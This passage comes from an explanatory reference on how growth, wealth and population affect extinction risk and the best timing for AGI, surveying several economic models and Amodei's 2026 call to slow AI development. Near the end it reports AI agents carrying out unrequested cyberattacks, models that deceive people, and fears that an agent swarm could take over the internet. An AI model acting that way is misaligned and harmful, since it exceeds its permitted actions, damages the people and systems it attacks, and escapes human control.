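Suppose a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the yearly risk doubles. But if people keep their consumption where it was and put the whole gain into safety, x halves. That alone would cut the risk to a quarter, so combined with the doubling from technology, the yearly risk halves. Even putting the whole gain into safety lowers the risk only if b is greater than a.

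Total risk is the sum of the yearly risks over the entire future. If the total is X, the chance of survival is e^(−X), so a total of 0.1 leaves a chance of about 90 per cent. A yearly risk that never falls, however small, adds up without limit, so the catastrophe eventually happens. Humanity can avoid this only if the yearly risk falls towards zero quickly enough.

### Less time at each dangerous level

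Suppose technology passes through five stages, after which the yearly risk is negligible. Each stage lasts ten years at normal speed and five at double speed (the numbers are this report's own illustration).

| Stage | Yearly risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
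| Total | | 9% | 4.5% |

Both worlds face the same yearly risks in the same order, but the faster one faces each for half as long. The faster world may not look safer at first, because after ten years its cumulative risk is 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the slower world.

Faster growth lowers the total risk only if the danger eventually passes and the faster world keeps its lead. If stage 5 lasted forever, neither the faster nor the slower world would survive, and faster growth could even bring the end sooner by moving people out of a safer early stage. A boom that fades brings the safer stages no closer, and it raises the yearly risk while it lasts if risk is still rising with technology.

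### Why richer people might give up more

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the yearly risk to fall because they see safety as a luxury, though the formula itself doesn't imply a fall. Somebody who can barely afford food won't give up much of it to avoid a small risk of death, but somebody with three cars may willingly give up one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

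How fast this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, a rate written here as c. If c is above 1, as most economic estimates suggest, people who balance safety against consumption sensibly will cut the yearly risk fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting survival, even if they care little about the distant future. If c is 1 or less, they won't cut it fast enough.

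The yearly risk therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and Works in Progress' *Securing posterity* compares it to a similar theory about pollution.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated such a path for a world that starts in 1949, with a, b and c set at 1, 2 and 1.5 and technology growing by 2 per cent a year. They chose the other settings so that the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall around 2049. By this reference's own calculation, the yearly risk peaks at about 0.18 per cent and, in the long run, halves roughly every 170 years. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

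*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. Health care has taken a rising share of spending, and research on alternative energy has grown sharply. But health spending may be weak evidence of how much people will spend on protection against extinction. A patient who pays for an operation gets the benefit herself, whereas such protection also benefits everybody who didn't pay.

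This second mechanism works through income per person. A larger population with the same average income might invent things faster, but people would be no richer, so they would have no new reason to choose safety over consumption.

### When inventing is the dangerous part

Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate state risk, the danger of living with a technology, from transition risk, the danger of inventing it. In their model, yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^z and halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(z−1).

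If z is 1, each technology carries the same transition risk however fast it arrives, so speed doesn't change the total. Kuruc gets the same result for population, which the next section covers. If z is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. This could happen if the next invention arrives before people have learned to handle the last one.

The next table, an illustration made for this report, combines the two kinds of risk with z set at 2. At today's speed, state risk contributes 8 per cent and transition risk 2 per cent in the first world, and these figures are swapped in the second.

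| Speed of progress | Total risk, mostly from existing technology | Total risk, mostly from inventing |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 17% | 8% |
| Today's | 10% | 10% |
| Twice today's | 8% | 17% |
| Four times today's | 10% | 32.5% |

In the first world the safest speed is twice today's, and in the second it is half today's. Stopping completely is worst in both, because people would then live with the existing dangers forever. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the general point from the 2025 version that transition risk can limit the safest growth rate, but any state risk keeps that rate above zero. So even if the safest rate is positive, the world may already be growing faster.

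Safety spending makes acceleration less dangerous. In the 2024 version, once people have started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if z is below 1 + b/(c − 1). This limit is 5 with the simulation's values, compared with 1 if people never change their safety spending.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result depends on an assumption about how safety measures work. Testing waste water for new diseases protects against ten risky experiments about as well as against one, so running the experiments together requires less testing. But ten laboratories need ten sets of protective equipment. AI safety work probably includes both kinds of measure. A method for detecting deception might work on many models, but researchers still have to test each model separately.

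*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same split to the last stage of AI development. At that stage, whether slower research is safer depends on how large the two risks are and how much protection safety research provides.

### How much AI risk a rich society should accept

Jones has also modelled dangerous inventions, but he reaches a more cautious conclusion about AI. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each advance carries some chance of killing everyone. If c is above 1, people eventually have so much that another advance isn't worth the risk, and the best policy is to stop. The total risk doesn't depend on how fast they reach that point.

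Jones's 2024 paper applies this reasoning to AI. According to *AI acceleration*, published by Faster, please!, he finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very careful about developing AI just to get richer, and that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger.

For example, suppose a year of a person's life is worth four times her annual consumption, roughly the ratio Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for today. If c is 2, unlimited wealth would make each year of her life only 25 per cent better, because she already has most of what consumption can give her. She should therefore refuse any gamble for unlimited wealth that carries more than a 20 per cent chance of death. The limit is 33 per cent if c is 1.5 and 11 per cent if c is 3 (these are this report's own calculations).

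Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, since longer lives directly offset the danger. In the same example, AI that also doubled the person's remaining years would raise the limit on acceptable risk from 20 to 60 per cent. But this counts only people already alive. Future generations would probably become rich without AI, so anyone who gives their lives much weight should accept far less risk.

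Jones also asked, in 2025, how much a society should pay to reduce AI risk. Under the same assumptions, someone with 40 years left to live, each valued at four years of consumption, should be willing to give up roughly 16 per cent of one year's consumption to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Across a whole country, that is a great deal of money, but it is unclear whether it could buy that much safety. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

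### Stopping at a dangerous level

In a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that draws on Aschenbrenner's work, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that getting stuck among dangerous technologies could be riskier than passing through them. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels until none were left, with no way of controlling climate change. He also worries that a long stagnation would leave people with worse values than they have now.

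In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, slow growth can be fatal even if it never stops. If technology grows in proportion to time raised to some power, instead of by a steady percentage, that power has to be above 5 with the simulation's values. Otherwise the yearly risk falls too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely.

This connects the model to population, a link that Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't discuss. In the idea production function, if population is constant, the level of technology eventually grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, technology improves by the same absolute amount each year, which is far too slow to avoid catastrophe. Only a β below 0.2 would be enough (this reference's own calculation, which assumes that people can consume in proportion to their technology). Taken literally, this means a population that levels off is doomed. But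 the catastrophe might take many centuries to arrive, and progress would no longer depend on population if AI systems did research.

MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation this century at 35 per cent. The effective altruists who assessed population growth in 2022 put it at 5 to 20 per cent. Stagnation here includes a large slowdown in growth as well as a complete stop, and a broader definition should give a higher estimate. The group thought evolution would favour people who want more children, so a population decline would probably last no more than a couple of centuries. They also doubted that the past fall in research productivity was regular enough to extrapolate with confidence. AI progress since 2022 supports a lower figure than MacAskill's.

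The effect of stagnation depends on how dangerous the world already is. In the simulation, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. If growth stopped for two centuries with the risk at that level, and then resumed, the chance of survival would fall from 65 per cent to about 53 per cent.

Trammell has also used a much lower figure. In the comments on leopold's post, a reader called riceissa began with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19 per cent chance of human-caused catastrophe over the next century, and guessed that only 0.3 to 4 per cent would remain if growth stopped now. Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies nobody has built yet. If the current risk were 1 per cent a century, he said, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8 per cent, since most of the danger would come from things like existing nuclear weapons.

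If the risk is 0.8 per cent a century, a two-century halt would lower the chance of survival by one percentage point. A permanent halt would take about 26 centuries to build up as much risk as Ord expects in one. Both results are this reference's own calculations. Stagnation would still be fatal eventually, but on these numbers it would be the safer choice for longer than most civilisations have lasted.

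A temporary halt to growth, unlike a permanent one, only postpones new technologies. In the model, it therefore adds the risk people face during the pause without removing any of the risk from those technologies. In practice, as the commenter Alex HT pointed out, people could keep developing clean energy or improving relations between China and the United States while the rest of the economy stood still. The yearly risk might then fall during the pause.

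### Whether real societies would choose safety

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that the model leaves out nearly all of the problem because it treats safety policy as a single decision that humanity makes together. If humanity decided like that, he argued, it would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. In reality, even the largest country gets only a small part of the benefit when it makes the world safer, and politicians care more about the next election. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear.

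These problems don't all weaken the model equally. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people gets $4 billion of that benefit, so it refuses to pay for the measure. If everyone's income doubles and c is 1.5, people will pay at least 2.8 times as much for the same protection, so the country's share is worth over $11 billion and it pays (this reference's own illustration). Growth can therefore lead even a country that counts only its own benefit to pay for safety, though later than it should.

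Rivalry is harder to overcome, because a richer country can afford more safety but also a bigger weapons programme, and so can its rival. One reply to Shulman was that neglect of future generations causes more underspending on safety than lack of cooperation does. Shulman answered that caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists wanted it to attack first because they feared a permanent tyranny. He seems right about AI, where companies and governments often justify speed by pointing to a competitor.

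Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, but they think it would have to be severe and long-lasting. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulation, because much of the benefit they expect from growth comes from reaching strict regulation sooner.

The philosopher David Thorstad had other doubts about the 2020 version. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) reports that he thinks technology, not consumption, creates the most worrying risks. For example, bioterrorism gets easier as people get better at making biological materials, however much anyone consumes. He also doubts that more safety work would be enough, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth, for instance, could be used as a weapon to deflect them towards it.

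Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model survives Thorstad's criticism. It answers his first point, because risk now rises directly with technology, but not his second. They assume that b is greater than a, which means people can always make the world safer by giving up enough consumption. If a is 1 and b is only 0.5, doubling technology while consumption stays level raises the yearly risk by about 41 per cent, even though all of the gain goes into safety. Nobody knows the true values of a and b for engineered diseases or AI.

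The values may not be constant. A group that reviewed the 2020 version with Trammell's help pointed out that safety measures could be weak today and become powerful later, perhaps because of AGI. The group thought the model should change people's minds only slightly, but was more confident that richer people would want to spend more on safety, a claim that doesn't depend on the exact formula.

The result can also fail if safety improves with time instead of with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which growing wisdom or better institutions reduce the danger at a fixed pace. Humanity then has a chance of survival if technology advances slowly, but survival becomes impossible if technology advances so fast that the danger grows faster than the protection. Wei Dai's argument in the last section has the same structure, since he expected concern about AI to grow whether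 or not the economy did.

### What an early AGI would change

Many of the graphs in the 2020 paper cover hundreds of years. Alex HT conceded that a boom raises risk at first and lowers it only later, so if AI transforms the world within 50 to 100 years, the benefit may never come. The 2024 simulation has the same problem, because more than 90 per cent of its remaining risk (by this reference's calculation) falls after 2049, when many forecasters expect AGI to exist already.

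AGI might also end the dangerous period much sooner than wealth would. In the discussion of Thorstad's paper, the commenter Larks said this was the main reason most people expect the danger to pass, and criticised Thorstad for mentioning it only in a footnote. Wei Dai thought an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would face no more surprises from new technology. Another commenter, titotal, called it wishful thinking to expect AGI to permanently reduce nearly all other risks to zero.

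If Dai is right, an earlier AGI reduces humanity's exposure to other risks. If those risks total 0.1 per cent a year, arriving 22 days sooner avoids about 0.006 percentage points of risk, and arriving a year sooner avoids 0.1 points. Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AGI itself by more than 0.1 points. If the other risks total 1 per cent a century, as Trammell supposed, that threshold falls to 0.01 points (all of these calculations are this reference's own). Both thresholds are low if the first AGI has anything like a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and people use the year to reduce that chance.

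## The view that population changes the speed of history but not its course

Kuruc argues that, to a first approximation, a larger population goes through the same history in fewer years, without changing how well people live or how many people ever live. Richer people may buy more safety, but a larger population does not necessarily make anyone richer.

Kuruc starts from a remark by the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote in 1968 that he wouldn't go back and halve the population of every past year, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that if each birth has the same chance of producing a Mozart, a smaller population would, on average, produce him later. But half as many people would be alive in each year before then, so on average the same number of people would live before him.

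### The same lives, sooner

As an earlier section showed, if λ is 1 and both the productivity of researchers and their share of the population stay constant, the level of technology depends only on the total number of person-years lived. So after another 50 billion person-years, a large population has the same technology as a small one would, whatever the value of β. This also holds if the share of people doing research rises as technology improves, because large and small populations still reach each level of technology after the same number of person-years.

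Suppose an invention needs another 80 billion person-years (this reference's own illustration). A population of 8 billion would reach the invention in 10 years, and a population of 8.8 billion would reach it in about 9.1 years. In both cases, people live 80 billion person-years without it.

People alive today may still prefer the faster history, because they would see more inventions in their own lifetimes. Kuruc gives an example in which 20 billion people ever live, each for 100 years, and an invention takes a trillion person-years. If half of them live in the first century and half in the second, the first group never has the invention and the second always does. If all 20 billion live at once, the invention comes after 50 years and everybody has it for half of their life, so the total benefit is the same but is spread more evenly.

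The result is exact only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.75, 10 per cent more people raise research effort by a factor of 1.1^0.75, or 7.4 per cent. The invention then takes about 9.3 years, during which 8.8 billion people live 81.9 billion person-years, nearly 2 billion more than the smaller population needed. If λ is 0.5, the invention takes 9.5 years and 83.9 billion person-years, and the speed-up is about half what it would be if λ were 1. For populations of constant size, the number of person-years needed is proportional to N^(1−λ).

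Most of the estimates of λ covered earlier are lower still. Kuruc thinks studies of individual firms are weak evidence of what would happen if the whole population grew, and he treats λ = 1 as a reasonable approximation. That assumption seems to favor his result, though he is open about the uncertainty.

### Six ways humanity could end

If humanity lasted forever, the speed of history wouldn't affect how many people ever lived. Kuruc therefore looks at six ways it could end.

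| What ends humanity | Example | Does a larger population mean more lives ever lived? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger per year | Asteroid | Yes |
| Danger per technology | Advanced AI | No difference if λ is 1, more if it is below 1, fewer if it is above 1 |
| Danger per person-year | Somebody who wants to kill everyone | No difference |
| Danger that falls with technology | Climate disaster that carbon capture could prevent | Yes |
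| Danger that rises with crowding | Ecological collapse | Only if risk rises less than in proportion to population |
| Low fertility itself | Births that stay below replacement | Yes |

The date of an asteroid strike doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so with a larger population, more people live before it hits. The extra lives are also the best ones, because they come last, when technology is most advanced.

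If an invention is dangerous, teamwork makes the outcome worse. When λ is above 1, a larger population reaches the invention after fewer person-years, so fewer people ever live. Duplicated work has the opposite effect, because it increases the person-years needed to reach the invention, so more people live.

If each person-year carries the same small chance of disaster, the expected number of person-years before disaster doesn't depend on population size. The same reasoning applies to an irreplaceable resource that everyone needs and uses up a little of.

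When better technology lowers the danger, a larger population gets the protection sooner. Kuruc also puts wealth-driven safety spending, the subject of the last section, in this category.

In the crowding case, the expected number of person-years is the population divided by the yearly risk. With 8 billion people and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total is 8 trillion. If 10 per cent more people raise the risk by 5 per cent, the total rises to about 8.4 trillion, but if they raise it by 20 per cent, it falls to about 7.3 trillion (again this reference's own illustration). Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, adds that populations change over many generations, so lower birth rates are a poor answer to environmental problems that need attention sooner.

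Low fertility, like the asteroid, limits the expected number of future person-years. For a constant population of 8 billion with a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, the expected total is about 800 billion more person-years, as many as for the shrinking population in the earlier example. A larger starting population or a slower decline raises the total.

Kuruc's best single guess is that λ is about 1 and that the main danger arises with each technology or each person-year lived. In that case, a larger population only speeds up history. But several of the other cases favour a larger population, so he concludes that it would probably increase the expected number of lives.

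That conclusion is about the number of lives, not the chance of survival. In the asteroid case, the larger population lives more person-years but dies out on the same day as the smaller one.

### Which cases fit AGI

The danger comes from building the first AGI, so doing so in 9.1 years instead of 10 doesn't change it, provided the builders are equally well prepared. λ affects only how many people live before AGI is built.

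Misuse fits the person-year case better. If anybody could use a powerful AI system to start a pandemic, 10 per cent more people would mean roughly 10 per cent more danger each year. In Kuruc's model, the larger population might also invent a defence about 10 per cent sooner, so the total danger would be about the same.

AGI also fits the fourth category if, as the last section described, it protects people from other dangers.

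AI progress now depends heavily on computing power, which grows far faster than the number of person-years, and this weakens the case for applying Kuruc's model to AGI. Suppose AGI is 10 years away and computing power keeps growing fivefold a year until then. Even if 10 per cent more people meant 10 per cent more computing power, AGI would arrive only 22 days sooner, not 11 months. The larger population would live about 87.5 billion person-years before AGI, and the smaller one 80 billion (this report's calculation). This is close to Kuruc's extreme case, in which λ is zero and population has no effect on the date. More people would live before AGI, but the chance that it goes wrong would hardly change.

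### Whether reaching everything earlier is a gain

Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, criticises a common argument for progress in general, that it has made life much better in the past and so more of it should be very valuable. He accepts that better technology improves life at the time and leads to further improvements, but argues that progress can't continue forever. He cites Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its current rate for 1 per cent of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as all of modern society.

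Once progress has ended, people's lives no longer depend on how early it began. Christiano says that if somebody had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run all the same things would have happened 100 years sooner. Humanity itself creates most of the problems that could permanently change its future, so faster progress brings the problems forward almost as quickly as the solutions. He thinks which kinds of progress come first matters more than how fast progress is overall. In his view, faster AI progress would greatly benefit people alive now, but understanding where AI is heading is probably more important.

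Toby Ord makes the argument more precise in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that puts everything, from science to moral norms, a year ahead of where it would have been. If humanity ends on a fixed date, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which may be much higher. If the end also comes a year earlier, they lose the year and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

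Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives approximate formulas for a small advance of δt years:

- fixed end: gain = (v_end − v_now) × δt
- end that moves: gain = −v_now × δt

Here v_now is the value of everything good in human life this year, minus everything bad, and v_end is the same for humanity's last year. Suppose the last year is worth ten times as much as this one (numbers invented for this reference). A year's advance then gains 9 units if the date of humanity's end is fixed, and loses 1 if the end comes a year earlier as a result. The advance would be worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date were more than one in ten. Asteroids and the death of the sun have fixed dates, while nuclear war and resource exhaustion would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress.

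Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so lowering the risk of extinction can easily matter more than advancing progress. If the future lasts a million years, each worth ten times as much as this one, reducing the risk by one in 100,000 is worth 100 units. Ord also notes that an advance could be good even if humanity's end comes earlier too, as long as humanity avoids the risk it would have faced in the skipped year. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent and the same long future, avoiding that risk would be worth about 10,000 units, far more than the 1 unit lost (both figures are this reference's own illustration). The most important question is therefore whether moving faster changes the risk.

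Population and wealth have different effects here. Suppose a fatal invention is 100 years away for a population of 8 billion, which would live 800 billion person-years before reaching it. If greater wealth made researchers 10 per cent more productive, the invention would arrive after 91 years, and people would live only 727 billion person-years before it. If the population were 10 per cent larger instead, the invention would arrive just as soon, but people would still live 800 billion person-years (this reference's own calculation, with λ = 1). This difference matters only to people who think a year is worth more when more people are alive to enjoy it, which some ethical theories deny.

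### What a larger population can't speed up

Natural dangers arise regardless of how fast technology advances. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a reader argued that humanity's survival might one day depend on how advanced it was when it faced an asteroid, a supervolcano or a visit from aliens. A yearly risk of 0.01 per cent adds up to about 10 per cent over a thousand years. Christiano thought the yearly risk was lower, and replied that being a year ahead avoids only one year's worth of it, however long progress lasts.

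The forecasters mentioned in the first section put the chance of natural extinction by 2100 at about 0.004 per cent. At that rate, reaching a perfect defence 0.9 years sooner would avoid a risk of about one in two million (this reference's calculation). Natural dangers are an exception to Kuruc's result, but a very small one over this period.

Knowledge can also be lost over time, as when the Tasmanians stopped making bone tools. A larger population lives the same number of person-years in less time, so it has less time to lose knowledge. This favours larger populations, but they also duplicate more work. Kuruc finds that, with a λ of 0.75, the smaller population has better technology after any given number of person-years if 0.1 per cent of knowledge disappears each year, but the larger one does if 0.3 per cent disappears.

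In a rough calculation made for this reference, whether a larger population ends up ahead depends on how fast technology is lost. Suppose research adds 1 per cent a year to technology in a world of 8 billion. Over 80 billion person-years, a world of 8.8 billion makes about 0.23 percentage points less progress because more research is duplicated. But it gets through those person-years nearly a year sooner, so it loses less technology along the way: 0.09 points less at the lower rate of loss and 0.27 less at the higher one. The larger world therefore ends up slightly behind at the lower rate and slightly ahead at the higher one. There is very little evidence about the true rate. Over a decade or two, both effects are too small to matter much for AGI.

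Preparation that takes calendar time is a more serious problem for the view. In an earlier version of the paper, Kuruc separates processes that advance with each year from those that advance with each human life. An ecosystem, for example, recovers at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people are alive, so a larger population gets less recovery per person. Some preparations for AGI may work the same way. Governments need time to negotiate treaties, and researchers can't learn how a system behaves over five years in less than five years.

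Suppose one such safeguard takes nine and a half years, however many people work on it. In Kuruc's model, a population of 8 billion builds AGI in 10 years, six months after the safeguard is ready. A population of 8.8 billion builds AGI about five months before the safeguard is ready. But if the extra people bring AGI forward by only 22 days, the safeguard is still ready more than five months before AGI. This illustration is the reference's own.

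## Whether extra time before AGI makes it safer

A delay before AGI lowers the total risk only if each extra year of preparation reduces the risk from AI by more than nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers add to the total that year. Preparation here means anything that makes AGI safer, from better training methods to treaties.

This rule assumes that a safe AGI would end most of the other dangers. If AGI did nothing to prevent nuclear war, waiting for AGI wouldn't add to the risk of nuclear war, and any useful preparation would justify a delay.

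### When waiting pays

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, puts the rule into mathematical form. Let q be the chance that AGI would wipe out humanity if somebody switched it on now, and h the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. Humanity has to survive until AGI arrives and then survive AGI itself, so after t years of waiting:

chance of success = e^(−ht) × (1 − q)

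Preparation makes q fall over time. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of success as long as:

yearly fall in q > h × (1 − q)

When q is small, the right-hand side is close to h, which gives the simple rule above.

Now suppose preparation removes a fixed fraction r of the remaining risk each year. The early years help most, because there is more risk to remove. Waiting stops being worthwhile when q has fallen to:

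q = h/(r + h)

In Binder's example, r is 10 per cent and h is 0.1 per cent, so the break-even risk is about 1 per cent (this reference's calculation). If AGI is more dangerous than that, humanity should wait. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher h than humanity as a whole, so it would accept a more dangerous AGI. If its h were 1 per cent, it would stop waiting once the risk fell to about 9 per cent.

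### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose each year of preparation cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, while other dangers add 0.1 points a year. Total risk then rises by 0.4 points for each year sooner that AGI arrives. The table applies this to a world 10 per cent richer, using the earlier date-shift formula. All its figures are this report's own illustration.

| | AI's inputs grow fivefold a year | AI's inputs grow 3% a year |
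|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives sooner by | 22 days | 3.2 years |
| Risk added by lost preparation | 0.03 points | 1.6 points |
| Other dangers avoided | 0.006 points | 0.3 points |
| Change in total risk | Up 0.02 points | Up 1.3 points |
| Change if the two yearly figures are swapped | Down 0.02 points | Down 1.3 points |

In the last row, preparation removes only 0.1 points of risk a year while other dangers add 0.5, so the same extra wealth makes the world safer. As Gan noted, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk, so it is uncertain even whether extra wealth raises or lowers the overall risk.

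The 1.3-point estimate is probably too high, because a year of preparation may reduce risk less when AI advances slowly. AGI would then be decades away, and researchers might have solved the easier safety problems long before it arrived. A steady cut of 0.5 points a year would also eliminate a 5 per cent risk in ten years, which is hard to believe.

Suppose instead that the risk starts at 5 per cent, preparation removes a tenth of what remains each year, and AGI is 20 years away. The first year of preparation removes 0.5 points. But after 20 years the risk is down to about 0.6 per cent, and another year removes only 0.06 points, less than other dangers add in a year. If AGI then arrived 3.2 years early, the total risk would fall by about 0.08 points instead of rising by 1.3. These figures are again this reference's own illustration. A richer world would also spend more on safety research,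 which over two decades could make up for some of the lost time.

### Counting the people who die during a delay

Binder counts only extinction as a harm of waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts deaths from illness and old age, about 170,000 a day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

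His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

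This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. But the model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, so this doesn't mean a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

His later models include that option. The table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a version of the model in which people care somewhat less about the distant future, dislike gambling with their lives, and would find life twice as good after a successful launch.

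| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

A short wait is enough when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon finished. When safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only slightly, so a long wait is worthwhile only if the starting risk is very high.

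The acceptable risk is far higher in Bostrom's approach than in Binder's. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the break-even risk is about 19 per cent in Bostrom's basic timing model, compared with about 1 per cent in Binder's example. Most of the gap comes from how much is lost by waiting, because Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life.

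That overstates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 per cent of the world's population. People in their twenties and thirties have decades left, but very few of them will die in the next five years. With an annual death rate of 0.76 per cent, the break-even risk falls to about 6 per cent. Both break-even figures are this reference's own calculations.

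Counting ordinary deaths can still reverse the earlier estimate. If a safe AGI eventually stopped nearly all deaths, having it 22 days sooner would save about 3.7 million people. If preparation lowers extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points a year, losing 22 days of it would be equivalent to about 2.4 million deaths among people alive today, fewer than the earlier arrival would prevent. But extinction would also prevent every future generation from being born, and anyone who gives those lives much weight should prefer the later date. Treatments for ageing developed without AGI would also reduce the number of deaths during the wait. Bostrom accepts this but doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are.

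When the extra time comes also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until AGI exists. After that, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the following year. The best plan in this scenario is to build AGI immediately and test it for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years sooner than it would otherwise have launched.

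If he is right, population and wealth affect the less valuable part of the time available, which is how long it takes to build AGI. Companies and governments decide how long to test it. But his rates of safety progress are assumptions, and the plan fails if nobody stops to test. He says it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to military projects or less careful countries, or chips and better methods might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

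### Amodei's call for an extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

He said he was speaking out because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

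Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. Today's models can deceive people and attack computer systems, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. This fits Bostrom's view that preparation is worth more once researchers have something close to the system they are preparing for.

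With the invented figures above, two extra years would lower the total risk by 0.8 points. Amodei seems to expect a larger benefit. If the risk were 10 per cent and two years halved it, each year would remove 2.5 points, 25 times what other dangers add in the estimate.

A delay this long would have to be deliberate, because no plausible recession or fall in births would cut computing power enough to cause it.

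Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

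Other AI leaders mostly agreed with him. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who promised to let in evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who said Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

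Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Because that is far longer than the United States' lead over China, he thinks it will probably require an international agreement. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such an agreement.

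In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes this. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country.

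Amodei and Lifland could both be partly right. Two extra years might reduce the risk from AGI by much more than other dangers add in that time, but still be far too short to make AGI safe. In that case, a short slowdown would be worthwhile and a longer one would be better.

### What companies have done with extra time

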